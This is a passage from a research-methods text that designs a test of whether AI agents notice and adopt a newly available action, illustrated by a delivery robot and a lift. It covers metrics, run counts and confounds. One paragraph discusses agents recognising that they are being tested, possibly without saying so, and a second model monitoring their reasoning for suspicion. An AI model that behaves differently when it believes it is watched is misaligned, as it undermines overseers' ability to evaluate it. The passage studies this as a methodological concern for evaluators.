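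Discovery needs a careful definition because a log records what the agent received but not what it noticed. In Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex program, retrieved 90% of the tools on the best paths, but only 20% of the tools it retrieved were relevant. A new command's name in such a list counts as a discovery even though the agent could easily overlook it. A trial should also mean using the action, not just reading about it.

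A measure of delay has to account for runs in which the agent never tries the lift. If 30 robots out of 100 try it after 5 trips on average and the other 70 never do, a reported delay of 5 trips would be misleading. The share of robots that have tried it after 1, 5, 20 and 100 trips is a better measure. In one comparison by Engländer and colleagues, agents that used the planted solution typically did so in the first quarter of the attempt. If the matched test shows the same pattern, the 100 trips after the change would be more than enough.

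Counting wasted trials requires some judgement. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) labels a failed step as exploratory if it was reasonable and taught the agent something, and as noise if the agent keeps repeating a failed approach without changing it. By this standard, the first ride in a lift that takes 16 minutes is useful exploration, but further rides are wasted if every ride takes that long.

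If ride times vary, a second ride may be sensible, and agents can repeat rides too often or too rarely. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a fixed budget of noisy measurements to find the best candidate in a simulated laboratory. Three spent most of the budget re-testing candidates, while one trusted single readings in some tests. Starting with constant ride times and adding noise in a later version would therefore be simplest.

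### The share of the available gain

The last score compares the agent's average return after the change with two reference values:

$$\text{share of gain}=\frac{V_{\text{agent}}-V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{old}}}.$$

$V_{\text{old}}$ is the return from keeping the old routine, $V_{\text{new}}$ is the best possible return with the new action, and $V_{\text{agent}}$ is what the agent achieves. Suppose the robot delivers 10 parcels per 100 minutes by ramp and could deliver 14 by taking the lift whenever there is no queue. If it delivers 11, its share of the possible gain is $(11-10)/(14-10)=25\%$. The remaining 75% is its regret against the best available action.

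*Failing to Explore* (2026) uses a simpler scale, dividing an agent's reward by the maximum. On that scale, this robot would score $11/14=79\%$, and one that never noticed the lift would score 71%. Dividing by the maximum is reasonable when an agent starts with nothing, but it makes opportunity-seeking hard to see when the old routine already earns most of the reward.

A share of 25% could mean that a quarter of the robots adopted the lift immediately and the rest ignored it, or that every robot adopted it three quarters of the way through the run. The rates and delays distinguish these cases. The share is negative if the agent loses more by searching than it gains. It is undefined when the lift is useless or harmful, because $V_{\text{new}}$ then equals $V_{\text{old}}$. In those runs, researchers should report the loss $V_{\text{old}}-V_{\text{agent}}$ instead.

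No agent can be sure of reaching 100%, because $V_{\text{new}}$ is calculated as if the agent knew about the lift from the start. A more realistic standard is the score of a short script, which could check for new routes every ten trips, try each new one once, and keep using the fastest. If the script delivered 13.6 parcels per 100 minutes, its share would be 90%. Simple scripts can be hard to beat. In *Failing to Explore*, they consistently did better than language models, which often settled early on a mediocre solution. On Karim and Keon's artificial data, all five models chose a worse final candidate than a basic script did.

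### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the true trial rate is 20% with the ramp open and 50% with it closed. The usual approximation for the number of runs in each group is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
=\frac{7.84\times(0.16+0.25)}{0.09}\approx36.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. A slightly more cautious formula gives 39 runs per condition, so 40 is a reasonable minimum. At 40 runs each, the 14 conditions of the smaller design would take 560 runs, and all 54 would take 2,160. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 20% versus 30%, takes about 290 runs per condition.

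The later scores also need more runs because fewer agents reach the stages they measure. If 90% of robots discover the lift and 30% of those try it, only 27% of runs can be used to measure adoption. Getting 40 such runs would take about 150 runs in total.

These figures assume independent runs. Ten runs in each of four buildings give less information than one run in each of 40, because a lift that is hard to notice will be hard to notice in all ten runs in its building. If the correlation between runs in the same building is 0.3, grouping the runs in tens multiplies the variance by $1+9\times0.3=3.7$, so the 40 runs are worth about 11 independent ones.

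Even if no robot uses a forbidden lift in 40 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

### Other explanations for a trial

An agent might ride the lift because it is drawn to anything new. To check this, researchers can add something equally noticeable but irrelevant, such as a command that changes the colour of the robot's lights, or give a familiar command a new name. An agent that tries these as often as the lift is probably responding to novelty. The irrelevant command has to look irrelevant from the start, because trying a lift that looks useful is sensible even if it turns out to be useless. An agent that likes novelty but ignores obviously irrelevant things could still pass as an opportunity-seeker. Researchers also can't use this control to tell a taste for novelty from a habit of checking every change in case it matters, which would itself be a form of opportunity-seeking.

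Obedience is harder to rule out, because an announcement can sound like a request. Park and colleagues found that wording can matter a lot. GPT-4.1 solved 63% of their maps with a neutral prompt, 80% when an added sentence told it to prioritise exploration, and 50% when the sentence favoured exploitation. The matched test should use the same neutral instructions in every condition and include visible and hidden lifts that nobody mentions. It could also announce the irrelevant command in the same words as the lift. Even so, training may have taught the model to use any tool that appears on its list, without considering whether it is better. In these runs, such a model could look the same as an opportunity-seeker.

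An agent may also recognise that it is in a test and look for the trick. To make this less likely, the change should come at an unpredictable time after many ordinary trips, and many runs should contain no change at all. A second model can read the agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion, as in Engländer and colleagues' study. The researchers checked 50 of that model's classifications by hand and found its evidence correct each time. But an agent can recognise a test without writing that down, and asking it afterwards is not much better because the question may suggest the answer. Comparing the results with logs from ordinary use would help if similar changes occur there, although the tasks and users would also differ.

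Prior knowledge is a particular problem with lifts, since any language model has been trained on text saying that they are often faster than ramps. An agent that switches immediately may be applying this knowledge rather than discovering anything. Researchers can remove such clues by giving routes arbitrary names. *ScrambleToolBench* removes meaningful names and documentation, so agents have to learn what a tool does by using it. Park and colleagues name their subtasks with random four-character codes, because even A, B and C could suggest an order. Karim and Keon scramble real protein data so that models can't answer from memory.

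Removing the clues changes what the test measures, because a sensible agent would use a good description to decide whether a new action is worth trying. An agent that ignores "route K7" may therefore still notice useful tools in practice. When Park and colleagues put meaningful names back in a pasta-cooking task, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%, with more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors. These results come from only four maps with five runs each, but they suggest that models use such clues differently. Researchers should run the test both with and without clues, though neither version can rule out the influence of more general knowledge, such as the expectation that developers usually add tools because they are improvements.

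Finally, random behaviour can look like curiosity. If a robot picks a random command on 5% of its steps and one command in ten is the lift, it has a 0.5% chance of trying the lift at each step, and will try it in 63% of 200-step runs. In Grams and colleagues' grids of rooms, a random policy ended with a smaller exploration gap than five of the 11 language models. It also had the largest exploitation gap, because it made poor use of what it found.

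The matched test should therefore include a random agent with the same number of steps. A real opportunity-seeker should try the lift more often than this agent, and should keep using it only when it is better. For language models, researchers can also vary the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Temperature had almost no effect on how often agents used the solutions that Engländer and colleagues planted, which suggests that random word choice wasn't the main reason agents used them.

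These checks can't rule out an agent that explores at random but learns well from the results, as an $\epsilon$-greedy learner does. Such an agent would discover, try and adopt the lift without judging whether a trial was worthwhile. Telling the agent how many trips remain would help identify it, because random exploration at a fixed rate doesn't depend on that number.
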